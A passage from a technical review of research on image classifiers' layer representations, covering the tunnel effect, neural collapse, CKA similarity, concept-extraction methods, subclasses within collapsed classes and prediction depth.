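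Here $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy at any layer, and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last hidden layer. They call a tunnel strong if the network retains less than 80% of $a_m$, and negligible if it retains at least 95%. They found 39 strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible.

Several choices in design and training made a large difference to the average share retained:

| Comparison | Lower share | Higher share |
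|---|---|---|
| Training without or with random crops and flips | 64% | 78% |
| VGG with 17 or 11 layers | 69% | 89% |
| VGG with or without pooling in its first two stages | 65% | 84% |

The number of classes mattered even more. When Harun and colleagues divided 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes rose. Adding images per class had little effect. Larger images also weakened the tunnel. An 11-layer VGG had a tunnel starting at layer 8 with images 32 pixels wide, but none with images 224 pixels wide. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak.

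They also found that the two parts of a network can overlap. In a 17-layer VGG trained on small images, accuracy on unfamiliar classes began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the trained classes didn't reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. Between those layers, the network was losing information about unfamiliar classes while the trained classes were still becoming easier to classify.

Images of a class may come together even in a network without a tunnel. The share retained measures how useful a layer is for unfamiliar classes, not how close images are to their class mean. With 1,000 classes, the class means can differ in up to 999 directions, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. A layer could therefore bring the images of each class together and still have enough directions to distinguish many unfamiliar classes. This would reconcile the weak tunnel in ResNet-50 with the steep late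 rise in purity that Doimo found in ImageNet networks.

### How general the late layers are

In one experiment, late layers trained to compress one set of classes worked just as well on another. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. They then swapped the late layers, which they call the tunnel, between the two saved networks. Accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0% with the original tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second task.

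Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and got the opposite result. Swapping the tunnels reduced accuracy on the first set from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. Compression that works for any classes may therefore occur only in easy tasks with few classes, although the two experiments also used different networks.

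### Whether late merging helps or harms

Whether late merging helps depends on what the network is for. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured how well each layer of a 17-layer VGG trained on 100 ImageNet classes could be used to detect images from outside those classes, and how well a probe on that layer could tell unfamiliar classes apart. Layers with stronger collapse were better for detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for telling unfamiliar classes apart (−0.60).

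Tight groups leave more empty space between them, so an unfamiliar image is easier to spot, but they preserve fewer of the details that distinguish one unfamiliar class from another. The correlations are across layers of one network, so other properties that change with depth could also contribute to them.

Harun and colleagues therefore controlled collapse directly. They added a penalty in the main part of the network that pushes each image's representation away from its nearest neighbour, and a module near the output with fixed, evenly spaced weights that encourages collapse there. They report that this design did well at both tasks, which is better evidence that collapse itself matters. Extra compressing layers seem to matter little for accuracy on the trained classes, since the shortened VGGs did about as well as the full ones.

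### Similarity between layers

Probes test each layer against labels, but researchers can also compare layers directly. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. CKA starts with a representational similarity matrix for each layer, a table of how similarly the layer represents each pair of images.

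Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the activations of two layers, with one row per image, after subtracting the average from each coordinate. The similarity matrices are $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and

$$\operatorname{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

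CKA doesn't use labels, so it can't show whether images of a class are converging. The following examples have two classes of two images each, arranged at the corners of a rectangle:

| First layer | Next layer | Same-class distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of a class 10 apart, classes 1 apart | The same rectangle, rotated | 10, then 10 | 1 |
| Images of a class 10 apart, classes 1 apart | Images of a class 0.1 apart, classes 1 apart | 10, then 0.1 | 0.02 |
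| Images of a class 2 apart, classes 10 apart | Images of a class coincide, classes 10 apart | 2, then 0 | 0.999 |

In the last two rows, images of the same class merge, but CKA is close to 0 in one case and close to 1 in the other. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. When differences between classes account for most of the variance, removing the spread within classes hardly changes CKA.

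In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, Masarczyk and colleagues found that activations changed considerably in the early layers but had high CKA with one another throughout the tunnel. As the last example shows, layers can be almost identical by this measure while the images of each class finish merging, so high CKA doesn't rule out further merging in the tunnel.

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. They also found that early layers learn similar representations on different datasets, while later layers don't. This supports the belief that shallow layers are more general and deep layers more task-specific. It doesn't show how far apart two pictures of cats are in shallow or deep layers.

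CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are few images and many coordinates. If two layers output unrelated random numbers for $n$ images, each with $D$ coordinates, the formula above gives approximately

$$\operatorname{CKA}\approx\frac{D}{n+D}$$

With 1,000 images and 9,000 coordinates, the result is about 0.9 even though the layers have nothing in common. This happens because each image is far more similar to itself than to any other image, so both matrices have large values on the diagonal. Masarczyk and colleagues used a corrected version that leaves out these self-comparisons.

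### Dissimilarity matrices ordered by class

A representational dissimilarity matrix contains distances instead of similarities. With squared distances, its entries follow directly from the similarity matrix:

$$d_{ij}^2 = K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Sorting the images by class puts all same-class pairs into square blocks along the diagonal. If images of a class converge, the distances in these blocks become small compared with those elsewhere. Let $a$ be the average squared distance inside the diagonal blocks, including the zero distance from each image to itself, and let $b$ be the average outside them. For $C$ equally large classes, the relative spread is

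$$R = \frac{C}{C-1}\cdot\frac{a}{b-a}$$

For the line at the start of the table of arrangements, $a$ is 8 and $b$ is 12, which gives the relative spread of 4 listed there. The same matrix gives the plain distance between images of a class, and the smallest entries in each row give the neighbour purity. Computing this matrix for each layer would therefore test three interpretations of the common picture on the same images. CKA can't do this because it reduces two matrices to one number.

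The blocks can also show structure within a class that is lost in an average. On the interleaved line, the squared distance between two points of class A is 1 if they are in the same tight pair and 361 to 441 if they are in different pairs, so the diagonal block for class A splits into two smaller blocks, one for each pair.

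## Whether parts and patterns merge into one concept per class

The simple patterns in an image classifier's shallow layers combine into larger ones, but the deep layers usually still represent a class with several concepts. A network can combine wheels and windows into a car without bringing all pictures of cars into one group, so evidence that patterns combine doesn't show that the images of a class merge.

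### Composition and merging

In composition, several patterns in one layer feed into a pattern in a later layer. For example, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* traces a concept of a wheel on the road in VGG16's ninth convolutional layer back to concepts of wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth.

Composition joins things that appear together in one image. This does not necessarily merge images that show different things. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $a$ for a wheel and $b$ for a window, each equal to 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is absent. A unit in the next layer that computes $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ outputs 1 only for images with both patterns. A car with wheels and windows in view is at (1,1) and a car with only its wheels in view is at (1,0), so they are 1 apart. The unit outputs 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, so they are still 1 apart in the next layer.

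Now let $a$ stand for the front of a car and $b$ for its side, and let the unit output $a+b$. A front view starts at (1,0) and a side view at (0,1), about 1.41 apart. The unit outputs 1 for both, so their representations merge in the next layer.

Both units combine two simpler patterns into a car pattern, and a diagram of the connections would look the same for both. Many studies of concepts produce such diagrams, which therefore can't show whether the images of a class come together.

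### Three ways to extract concepts

The first way starts from labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the researchers choose a concept such as "striped", collect images that show it (30 were sometimes enough), and add a set of random images. The concept's direction at a layer is the one at right angles to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates the two sets. To test whether the concept affects a class, they calculate how the class score changes when an image's activation vector moves slightly in that direction:

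$$S = \nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$ at layer $\ell$, $h_k$ turns that vector into the score for class $k$, and $v$ is the concept direction. The concept's score for the class is the fraction of the class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Even a random set of images gives some direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and drop a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted" as a concept for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, despite its high score there.

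With labelled examples, researchers can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Clustering doesn't require choosing concepts in advance, because it groups similar activation vectors from a layer, and people then look at the images in each group and name what they have in common.

Factorization, the third way, lets one image contain several concepts. *CRAFT* (2023) cuts images into crops and stacks the crops' activation vectors into a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. It then approximates $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

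$$A \approx UW^\top, \qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

The columns of $W$ are concept directions, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Suppose the vector for "wheel" is (2,0,1) and the vector for "road" is (0,3,1). A crop with one part of each has the vector (2,3,2). Factorization can describe this crop as a wheel plus a road. Clustering must assign it to a single group, either the road group, which is closer than the wheel group, or a third group for wheels on roads. Factorization can therefore find two concepts in a layer where clustering finds three.

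### Clusters of whole layers and of single locations

Konforti and colleagues compared clusters across the layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first was a fully connected network with six layers, with 1,000 units in each of the first five. They sorted each layer's activation vectors into 40 clusters, using a model that treats each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread. They then ordered the clusters in each layer by their most frequent class and measured the distances between all the cluster centres.

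In layers 3 to 5, blocks of short distances appeared along the diagonal, which means that clusters dominated by the same class had become more similar to each other than to other clusters. Konforti and colleagues interpret this as a progression from representing the input to representing the class.

The blocks don't show that each class had become a single group. With 40 clusters for ten classes, each class averages about four. If all images of a class sat almost on one point, the model could still divide them into four clusters with nearly identical centres, which would produce a block. Four distinct groups would also produce a block if they were closer to each other than to other classes.

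Konforti and colleagues also followed a misclassified image of a car through this network. At layer 3 it belonged to a cluster whose images mostly moved to car or truck clusters in the next layer. The image showed the car's unusual rear, which resembled the front of a truck. It moved to a truck cluster and stayed among trucks until the output. So some cars and trucks still shared a cluster at layer 3, much as single classes in ResNet152 separated late from larger groups of similar images.

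The second network was ResNet20, a small convolutional network with shortcuts. Each location in a layer's feature maps had its own vector, so the clustering used many vectors per image. No blocks appeared at any depth, and the dominant class made up a relatively small share of each cluster. The clusters stayed local and diverse even in the top layers, where every location receives input from the whole image. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the final classification is based on several dissimilar class-related patterns that appear together in different parts of the image.

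The choice of what to cluster could explain much of this difference. Suppose half the locations in every car picture have the vector (1,0), for wheels, and the other half have (0,1), for windows. Clustering the locations gives two dissimilar patterns that never merge. But the average over locations is (0.5,0.5) for every car picture, so clustering the averages instead gives a single pattern. ResNet20 averages over locations just before its final layer, so its classification depends only on these averages.

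There is some evidence that real networks behave like this. Average pooling sharply reduced the nearest-class-centre mismatch in Ben-Shaul and Dekel's networks. Konforti and colleagues counted how often each pattern appeared in an image, regardless of location, and trained a linear classifier on the counts. For the last layer, the classifier's error was close to ResNet20's own 8.8%, and using more than 50 patterns did not improve it. In the other layers, more patterns gave better results. The patterns at single locations thus identify the class well together, even though they are dissimilar. The best results came from patterns trained to make this classification accurate, so ordinary clusters might do less well.

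The two networks also differ in design, and the experiment can't separate the effect of design from the effect of the unit clustered. Clustering ResNet20's averaged vectors would help separate them. Still, the ResNet20 result shows that not all of the top locations represent the class of the whole image.

For ImageNet, Konforti and colleagues drew graphs of the patterns that lead to a class. To choose which patterns to draw, they gave each lower pattern $t$ a score for its contribution to a higher pattern $s$:

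$$\text{score} = Q_t\,\log\frac{P(t\mid s)}{P(t)}$$

$Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ appears in the part of the image that feeds $s$, and the fraction compares how common $t$ is there with how common it is overall. A pattern that appears 20 times and is four times as common there as overall scores about 28, while one that appears 100 times but is only as common there as overall scores 0.

In VGG-16, the main patterns for "pineapple" in the top convolutional layer were a grassy head, a pineapple body, and a rough texture with a rounded lower edge. The grassy head came mostly from a vegetation pattern in the layer below, which came from green textures and diagonal lines. The body came from yellow and brown textures. Simpler patterns combine into more complex ones here, but the three patterns in the top layer remain separate.

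The researchers chose the number three by drawing only the three most influential patterns in each layer. They also set the total number of patterns in advance, at 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 in the four layers they analysed, within the limits of their hardware's memory. Because they chose totals that rise with depth, the totals can't show whether concepts become fewer.

### From "animals" to "dog"

A method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance should give better evidence on this question. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) usually average each feature map over its locations, rescale every unit by its largest activation, and look for dense regions of images with similar activations. A group needs at least five images, and images outside these regions can remain ungrouped.

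In a small CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, many dog pictures belonged to a group of animals in the first convolutional layer. In the second, they belonged to a group of animal heads. In the output layer, they were in a group that the network labelled "dog", which also included one bird and one horse. Similarly, in ResNet50, a picture of a moving van was grouped first with objects in nature, then with vehicles, and then with other moving vans.

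In these examples, a class emerges as narrower groups replace broad ones. Doimo and colleagues found the same order in the density peaks of ResNet152.

The names of the groups are less certain than the sequence suggests. Elsewhere, Bäuerle and colleagues describe the dog pictures as moving from brown and white animals through furry animals to dogs. If "brown and white animals" is the better name for the first group, its images may be grouped by colour. In an informal study, eight machine-learning practitioners named several of the groups and mostly agreed. Their agreement shows that the images in a group have something visible in common, but not that the network groups them for that reason.

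Bäuerle and colleagues found separate groups for upright, left-leaning and right-leaning MNIST 1s in the first convolutional layer of a small network. One class can therefore start as several visually coherent groups. Tracing these three groups to the output would directly test whether groups within a class merge.

Some groups in Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, contain images that were in no group in the early layers. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that these images share few simple features and so can be grouped only in later layers. This would be a real case of late merging, but they sampled only about 1% of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, or roughly 12 per class. Nearly half of a class's sampled images would therefore have to be close together before a group of only that class could form. On CIFAR-10, larger samples generally produced more groups.

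The grouping also depends on how the researchers summarise each feature map. In an early layer of Inception V3, pictures with an artificial white background formed three groups when the summary included only the average activation. When it also included the standard deviation, most of these pictures formed one group in the same layer.

The sequence of groups can also differ between networks. In Inception V3, pictures of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds, moved from a group of pictures with uniform backgrounds to a group of blue birds, and then to a group of indigo buntings. Bäuerle and colleagues could not find the blue-bird group in a version of ResNet50. They picked such examples by hand and say their method can't provide a complete set of concepts or a quantitative evaluation of a network.

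### How many concepts remain

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* gives the most systematic count of concepts at each depth. It takes 50 images of one class and, starting at the deepest layer, divides each image into regions with similar activations. At each shallower layer, it subdivides those regions further. It then passes each region through the network with the rest of the image blanked out, and sorts the resulting vectors from all 50 images into 25 clusters. It discards the small clusters and treats the rest as concepts.

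In an analysis of every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, at 30% to 40% of the network's depth, and fell to about two in the final layer. The pattern was similar in two convolutional networks and a transformer. The last two concepts were typically the object and its background. For tow trucks in VGG16, one was the truck and the other covered things such as roads, trees, people and the car being towed.

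An object and its background are parts of the same image, so their concepts can stay separate even if the images of a class have merged. Jays in GoogLeNet are a better test of merging. The last layer analysed had two background concepts and two bird concepts, one for blue jays and one for other jays, so the network still separated different images within one class.

The fall from 20 concepts to two looks like strong evidence for partial merging, but the method itself favours it. Because the researchers subdivide the deep regions to get the shallow ones, a shallow layer always has at least as many regions per image as a deeper one. This table shows the figures for ResNet50, with the last column calculated from the region size:

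| Group of layers | Average concepts per class | Average region size, share of image | Regions needed to cover an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 11.9% | 8 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 23.9% | 4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 47.9% | 2 |

In the last three groups, the number of concepts is close to the number of regions that fit in an image. If the average region covers half the image, finding one concept for the object and one for the background is unsurprising. Each region may still contain several small patterns, but the method doesn't search for them there. The peak of 20 is also close to the researchers' limit of 25.

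Region size is at most part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for the smaller number of concepts before the peak. Larger regions may also reflect a real change in the network, since each deep unit receives input from a larger part of the image. But the count would be more convincing if the regions had been the same size at every layer.

The count also differs from that of Bäuerle and colleagues, who found fewer groups in early layers than in late ones. The two results are compatible because the methods group different things. Bäuerle and colleagues group whole images from all classes, and these groups split into narrower ones in deeper layers. The concepts in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* are regions from images of one class, and their number falls as the regions grow. Neither method shows small groups of images joining to form a class.

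*CRAFT* comes closer to showing that concepts merge. It reports that some concepts combine into one at certain layers, which makes the result hard to understand. To separate them, the researchers take the 10% of crops where an unclear concept is strongest and factorize their activations at an earlier layer. In experiments with people, the sub-concepts were more coherent than the original concept.

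This suggests that an earlier layer separates patterns that a later layer represents together. But factorization returns the number of concepts the researcher requests, so a merged concept might only mean that the researcher requested too few at the deeper layer. Factorizing the same crops at that layer into more concepts would test this.

The network doesn't need to merge the concepts of a class before its final layer. That layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum, so it can add evidence from a tow truck and the road around it even if no earlier unit represents both. In convolutional networks, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* found that both object and background concepts had strong connections to the class score.

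### Following labelled concepts through the layers

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* found that colours were still easy to detect in the deep layers, possibly because colour helps identify some classes. "Red" was important for fire engines, for example, so a network that discarded colour for all images would lose useful information.

*ConceptFlow* used lists of labelled concepts arranged in levels from simple to complex. The MNIST list had 21 concepts on three levels: strokes, local shapes, and digits. The researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers to decide whether a digit was odd or even. For photographs of ten kinds of animal, they used 49 concepts on four levels and a five-layer network that separated carnivores from herbivores.

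The researchers measured how relevant each concept was to each filter in a layer, then compared neighbouring layers. They connected a concept in the earlier layer to one in the later layer if the relevance of the two rose and fell together over many images. For the digit 7, a vertical stroke and a curve led to a cornered shape, which led to "digit 7". In both networks, connections in deeper layers led more often to complex concepts.

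On MNIST, however, the most common links between filters ran both from simple to complex concepts and from complex to simple ones. If concepts progressed steadily from strokes to digits, most links would run from simple to complex. The measure also counts strong negative relationships, so a link can connect two concepts that tend to exclude each other.

These results provide little evidence about whether a class ends with one concept. The network only had to separate odd digits from even ones, so 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 all belonged to one class. Its last layer focused on "digit 7", which suggests that the digits in this class had not merged. But the list of concepts included none for odd digits in general, so the method could not have found one.

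Another problem is that the concept assigned to a shallow filter also depends on the deeper layers. To assign concepts, the researchers generated a picture of the pattern that a filter captures, blended it with the input image, and passed the result through the whole network to a module they had trained to recognise the concepts. And because a 7 has a cornered shape, the concepts "7" and "cornered shape" may be correlated even if neither causes the other.

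*In Search of Meaning* (2025) compares labelled concepts with clusters discovered in the same activations. Bíla and Farkaš used an MNIST network with three hidden layers and four concepts that occur in the digits. At each layer, they trained nonlinear classifiers to recognise the concepts. They also clustered the activation vectors, without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and trained the same kind of classifier to predict each image's cluster.

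Average accuracy rose with depth for both clusters and concepts, and was higher for clusters. Higher accuracy is expected for clusters because their vectors are already close together, whereas a concept's images may be scattered across the space. In any study of clusters, a cluster can therefore be easy to separate without matching anything a person would recognise.

The rise for the labelled concepts has two possible explanations. The network may represent the concepts themselves more clearly in its deeper layers, or it may only separate the digits from each other, which could let a curved boundary enclose all the digits that have a given concept. Bíla and Farkaš favour an explanation of the second kind, in which concepts tied to certain classes separate as the classes do. Testing concepts that vary among images of the same digit, such as tilt, would help to decide between the two. Their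 study was a pilot, and they plan to extend it to colour images.

### Whether the concepts reflect what the network computes

All counts of concepts assume that the extracted concepts are the ones the network uses. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), tested this assumption for seven methods that extract concepts without labels. They call a set of concepts faithful if it reproduces the network's outputs. For each class $i$, they add up the amounts of its concepts in an image, weighted by the importance that the method gives to each one:

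$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h)$$

$P_k(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the activation vector $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. They turn these scores into probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compare them with the network's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|$$

An error of 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, and an error of 1 means they don't overlap at all. The main test used a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, with five concepts per class.

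None of the methods was faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time), still had an average error of 0.195. *CRAFT* matched the network's predicted class for 90.6% of images, but its error was 0.878. A set of concepts can identify the network's top class without capturing most of how the network scores the other classes.

One likely cause is that most of the methods extract a class's concepts only from images of that class. These concepts then describe images of other classes poorly. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* also uses images of one class at a time, so it may have the same weakness, although Kumar and Ahuja did not test it. Their result means that a short list of extracted patterns leaves out much of what the network uses, even if those patterns are present in the activations. Finding two concepts in a layer is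 therefore not good evidence that only two exist.

Earlier checks of faithfulness could give misleading results. Kumar and Ahuja tested two of them on an explanation built directly from the network's final weights, which is faithful by definition. They also tested them on versions of that explanation with random parts. One check gave a perfect score even when the importance values were random. In the other, the faithful explanation matched the network's label on 9% of images, while a completely random one matched it on 98%.

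They also argue against tests that delete a concept and look for a fall in accuracy, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. Two of the studies above rely on such tests. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, suppressing an extracted concept reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. In *ConceptFlow*, removing about 30% of the connections, chosen because they carried concepts, reduced accuracy on MNIST to about 50%. These results suggest that the concepts and connections matter, but not that they are all the classifier uses.

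Concepts from labelled examples have passed a test that avoids this problem. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the concept scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched that accuracy. The test covers only two simple concepts per class, but it compares the scores with an independent measure of what the network used.

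The number of concepts remains the hardest setting to justify. Kumar and Ahuja note that earlier studies chose it arbitrarily, using 10 in one method and 25 in two others. When they increased it, four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. Two others, which represent each concept with several directions instead of one, improved steadily and then levelled off. The number at which the error levels off could estimate how many concepts a layer needs, and comparing that estimate across layers would test merging better than counting clusters does. This currently works only for the last layer, because the measure relies on class scores being a weighted sum of the concepts, which isn't true of earlier layers.

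## Subclasses and images that do not merge

Looking for subclasses is more direct than counting concepts as a way to find out whether a class merges into one group. Subclasses are visually distinct groups of images within one labelled class, such as cut and whole apples. If they stay apart in the deep layers, the class has not merged, even if the network labels all its images correctly.

### Subclasses that share an output

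Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, built a program that shows how a network responds to the images of one class. At a chosen layer, it calculates the correlation between the responses to each pair of images, then reorders the images so that those with similar responses are next to each other. If the class contains subclasses, the table of correlations has several blocks of high values. The table for ImageNet's mushroom images had several blocks, including one for red mushrooms.

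Alsallakh and colleagues write that users can watch such subclasses emerge over successive layers. If a class becomes more divided with depth, that is the opposite of the claim that several concepts reduce to one per class. However, their published example covers one class at one layer, so it doesn't show how common this is.

Subclasses can stay apart and still get the same label, because the final layer adds up evidence from many units. But a subclass that lacks one of the main features of its class may not get the right label. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the four units most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, dotted objects, bumpy objects, and triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries didn't activate the unit for red objects, and GoogLeNet often misclassified them.

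Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, tested whether networks keep subclasses apart when the labels give them no reason to. They trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs, then looked for groups of the same breed:

1. For each image, they recorded whether each unit was active (above zero) or not, and ignored how active it was.
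2. They picked a target image and found the few images with the most similar pattern of active units.
3. Among the units with the same state in all of these images, they selected a small number whose state was most unusual in the remaining images.
4. They collected every image in which the selected units had that state. They call the result a relaxed decision region.

This table gives the average share of images in a group that showed the same breed as the target, for 50 randomly chosen targets:

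| How the group was formed | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed decision region | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| Nearest images by pattern of active units | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Nearest images by plain distance | 18% | 17% | 28% |

The pictures show 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, with roughly the same number of images per breed. Groups that separated cats from dogs but ignored breed would score about 5%. The networks therefore preserved some information about breed, although most images in each group were of other breeds. The test is reliable only if the networks started from random weights, because ImageNet labels many dog breeds and a network pretrained on it would already have learned them.

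The claim that each class ends with one concept fails here too. Neighbour purity can still be high, because a beagle image surrounded by other beagles is also surrounded by dogs. The breeds were harder to find by plain distance than by the pattern of active units, so studies that rely on plain distance may miss subclasses.

A class can also occupy several regions in an object detector, a network that locates the objects in a picture as well as naming them. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) calculated a separate vector for each object, made up of the weights $v_k$ for which the weighted sum of a layer's feature maps, $\sum_k v_k f_k(x)$, best matched the object's outline. It then clustered these vectors. In the detector YOLOv5, the vectors for cars formed three clusters, one each for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars.

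When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered cars, buses and trucks together, they got 18 clusters for the three classes. Only 77% of the vectors were in a cluster where their own class was the most common. The truck class included pickups and vans, and some of the pickups fell into a cluster of cars.

These results are weaker evidence about image classifiers. A detector has to output the size and position of each object, and representing near and far cars differently can help it do this. The number of clusters also depends on a threshold the researchers chose.

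### Recovering fine labels from a collapsed layer

Subclasses should be hardest to find at a last hidden layer that has reached neural collapse, where the representations of images in each class nearly coincide. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for them there. They combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 using only one label for each pair. The collapse ratio and the spacing of the class means both indicated neural collapse for the five pairs.

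To see whether the two halves of each pair had merged, they calculated the average squared distance between images of every two original classes:

$$D_{ij} = \operatorname{Ave}_{u\in i,\;v\in j}\,\|h_u-h_v\|^2$$

Here $h_u$ is the activation vector of image $u$, and the average covers every pairing of an image from original class $i$ with one from original class $j$. When $i=j$, it includes each image's zero distance to itself. These values also give the distance between the means of two original classes:

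$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 = D_{ij}-\tfrac12\left(D_{ii}+D_{jj}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues found that $D_{ij}$ for aeroplanes and dogs was small compared with the distances between pairs, but larger than the average distance within each original class, so the two classes had not merged completely. A difference was still visible after 1,000 epochs of training, although no label had distinguished aeroplanes from dogs.

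They then tried to recover the ten original labels from the activations. For each pair, they used t-SNE, a method that draws similar points close together, to reduce the training images' activation vectors to two dimensions, and split the result into two clusters. They trained a linear classifier on the full activation vectors with these clusters as labels, and tested it on CIFAR-10's test images. For scoring, they matched the clusters to the original classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy.

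The classifier labelled more than 93% of test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the two halves of each pair had been indistinguishable, its accuracy could not have been much above 50%. The differences between the halves can't just be memorised details of the training images, because the classifier also worked on new ones. But the researchers had to specify that each pair contained two subclasses.

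This is possible because measures of collapse do not reflect the structure of the remaining spread within classes. Suppose the layer has two coordinates, with the images of aeroplanes and dogs centred on (0,0) and those of cars and frogs on (10,0). The second coordinate is about 0.01 for aeroplanes and about −0.01 for dogs, with a random variation of 0.001, and cars and frogs differ in the same way.

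The within-class spread is then $0.01^2+0.001^2=0.000101$, and the between-class spread is 25. The relative spread is about 0.000004, small enough to look like complete collapse. The gap between aeroplanes and dogs is still 20 times the random variation and accounts for 99% of the spread within the pair, so a linear classifier can separate the two by giving the second coordinate a large weight.

In the real network, relative spread fell as the common picture predicts, and images with the same training label came close together. But the claim that they form a single group with no internal structure does not hold.

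### When the fine labels could not be recovered

The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet (a convolutional network with many shortcuts), but not in VGG. Its strength also depended on the training settings. Subclasses therefore don't always remain distinct under neural collapse. Yang and colleagues don't explain why VGG differed.

Similar subclasses were also harder to separate. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, officially grouped into 20 sets of five related classes. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these 20 labels, bicycles and motorcycles mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When they grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses were much easier to tell apart.

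The evidence for CIFAR-100 comes from looking at t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate or hide gaps between clusters. It still suggests that the CIFAR-10 result depends partly on pairing very different things, such as cats and ships. The subclasses of an ordinary class are usually more alike, so more of them may merge.

During training, images of aeroplanes first grouped together, as did images of dogs, and the two groups moved towards each other only later. Here small groups joined to form a class, as the common picture suggests, whereas in ResNet152 classes formed across depth by splitting off from larger groups. However, the small groups joined over training time at a single layer, and they stopped before merging completely.

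Yang and colleagues also did the opposite experiment, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. Early in training, the images formed ten groups, one for each original class. By the end, training on the two labels had partly reversed this merging by separating the halves of each class, though they were still closer to each other than to other classes.

Researchers have proved in a simple case that images with the same label can stay in separate groups. The data consist of four clusters, two for each of two labels, whose centres are at right angles to one another. After a certain amount of training, a network with one hidden layer places images from one cluster much closer together than images from different clusters with the same label.

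The proof requires the number of training images to be well below the cube root of the number of input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the proof applies only to training sets of far fewer than 15 images, but CIFAR-10's has 50,000. The proof also covers only a stage of training when the hidden units' responses are still small, so it doesn't explain why the subclasses survive long after the network fits every label.

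### How early the network settles on a label

Averages over a class can hide large differences between its images. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers each image needs before its neighbours agree with the network's final answer. At each of a series of layers, they found the image's 30 nearest training images and took the most common label among them, $\hat y_\ell(x)$. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's output $\hat y(x)$:

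$$\text{depth}(x)=\min\{\ell : \hat y_m(x)=\hat y(x)\ \text{for all}\ m\ge\ell\}$$

For example, suppose the network labels an image "cat", and the most common labels among its neighbours at six successive layers are frog, cat, dog, dog, cat and cat. The prediction depth is the fifth layer, because the match at the second layer didn't last. The definition uses the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so an image can have a low prediction depth and still be misclassified.

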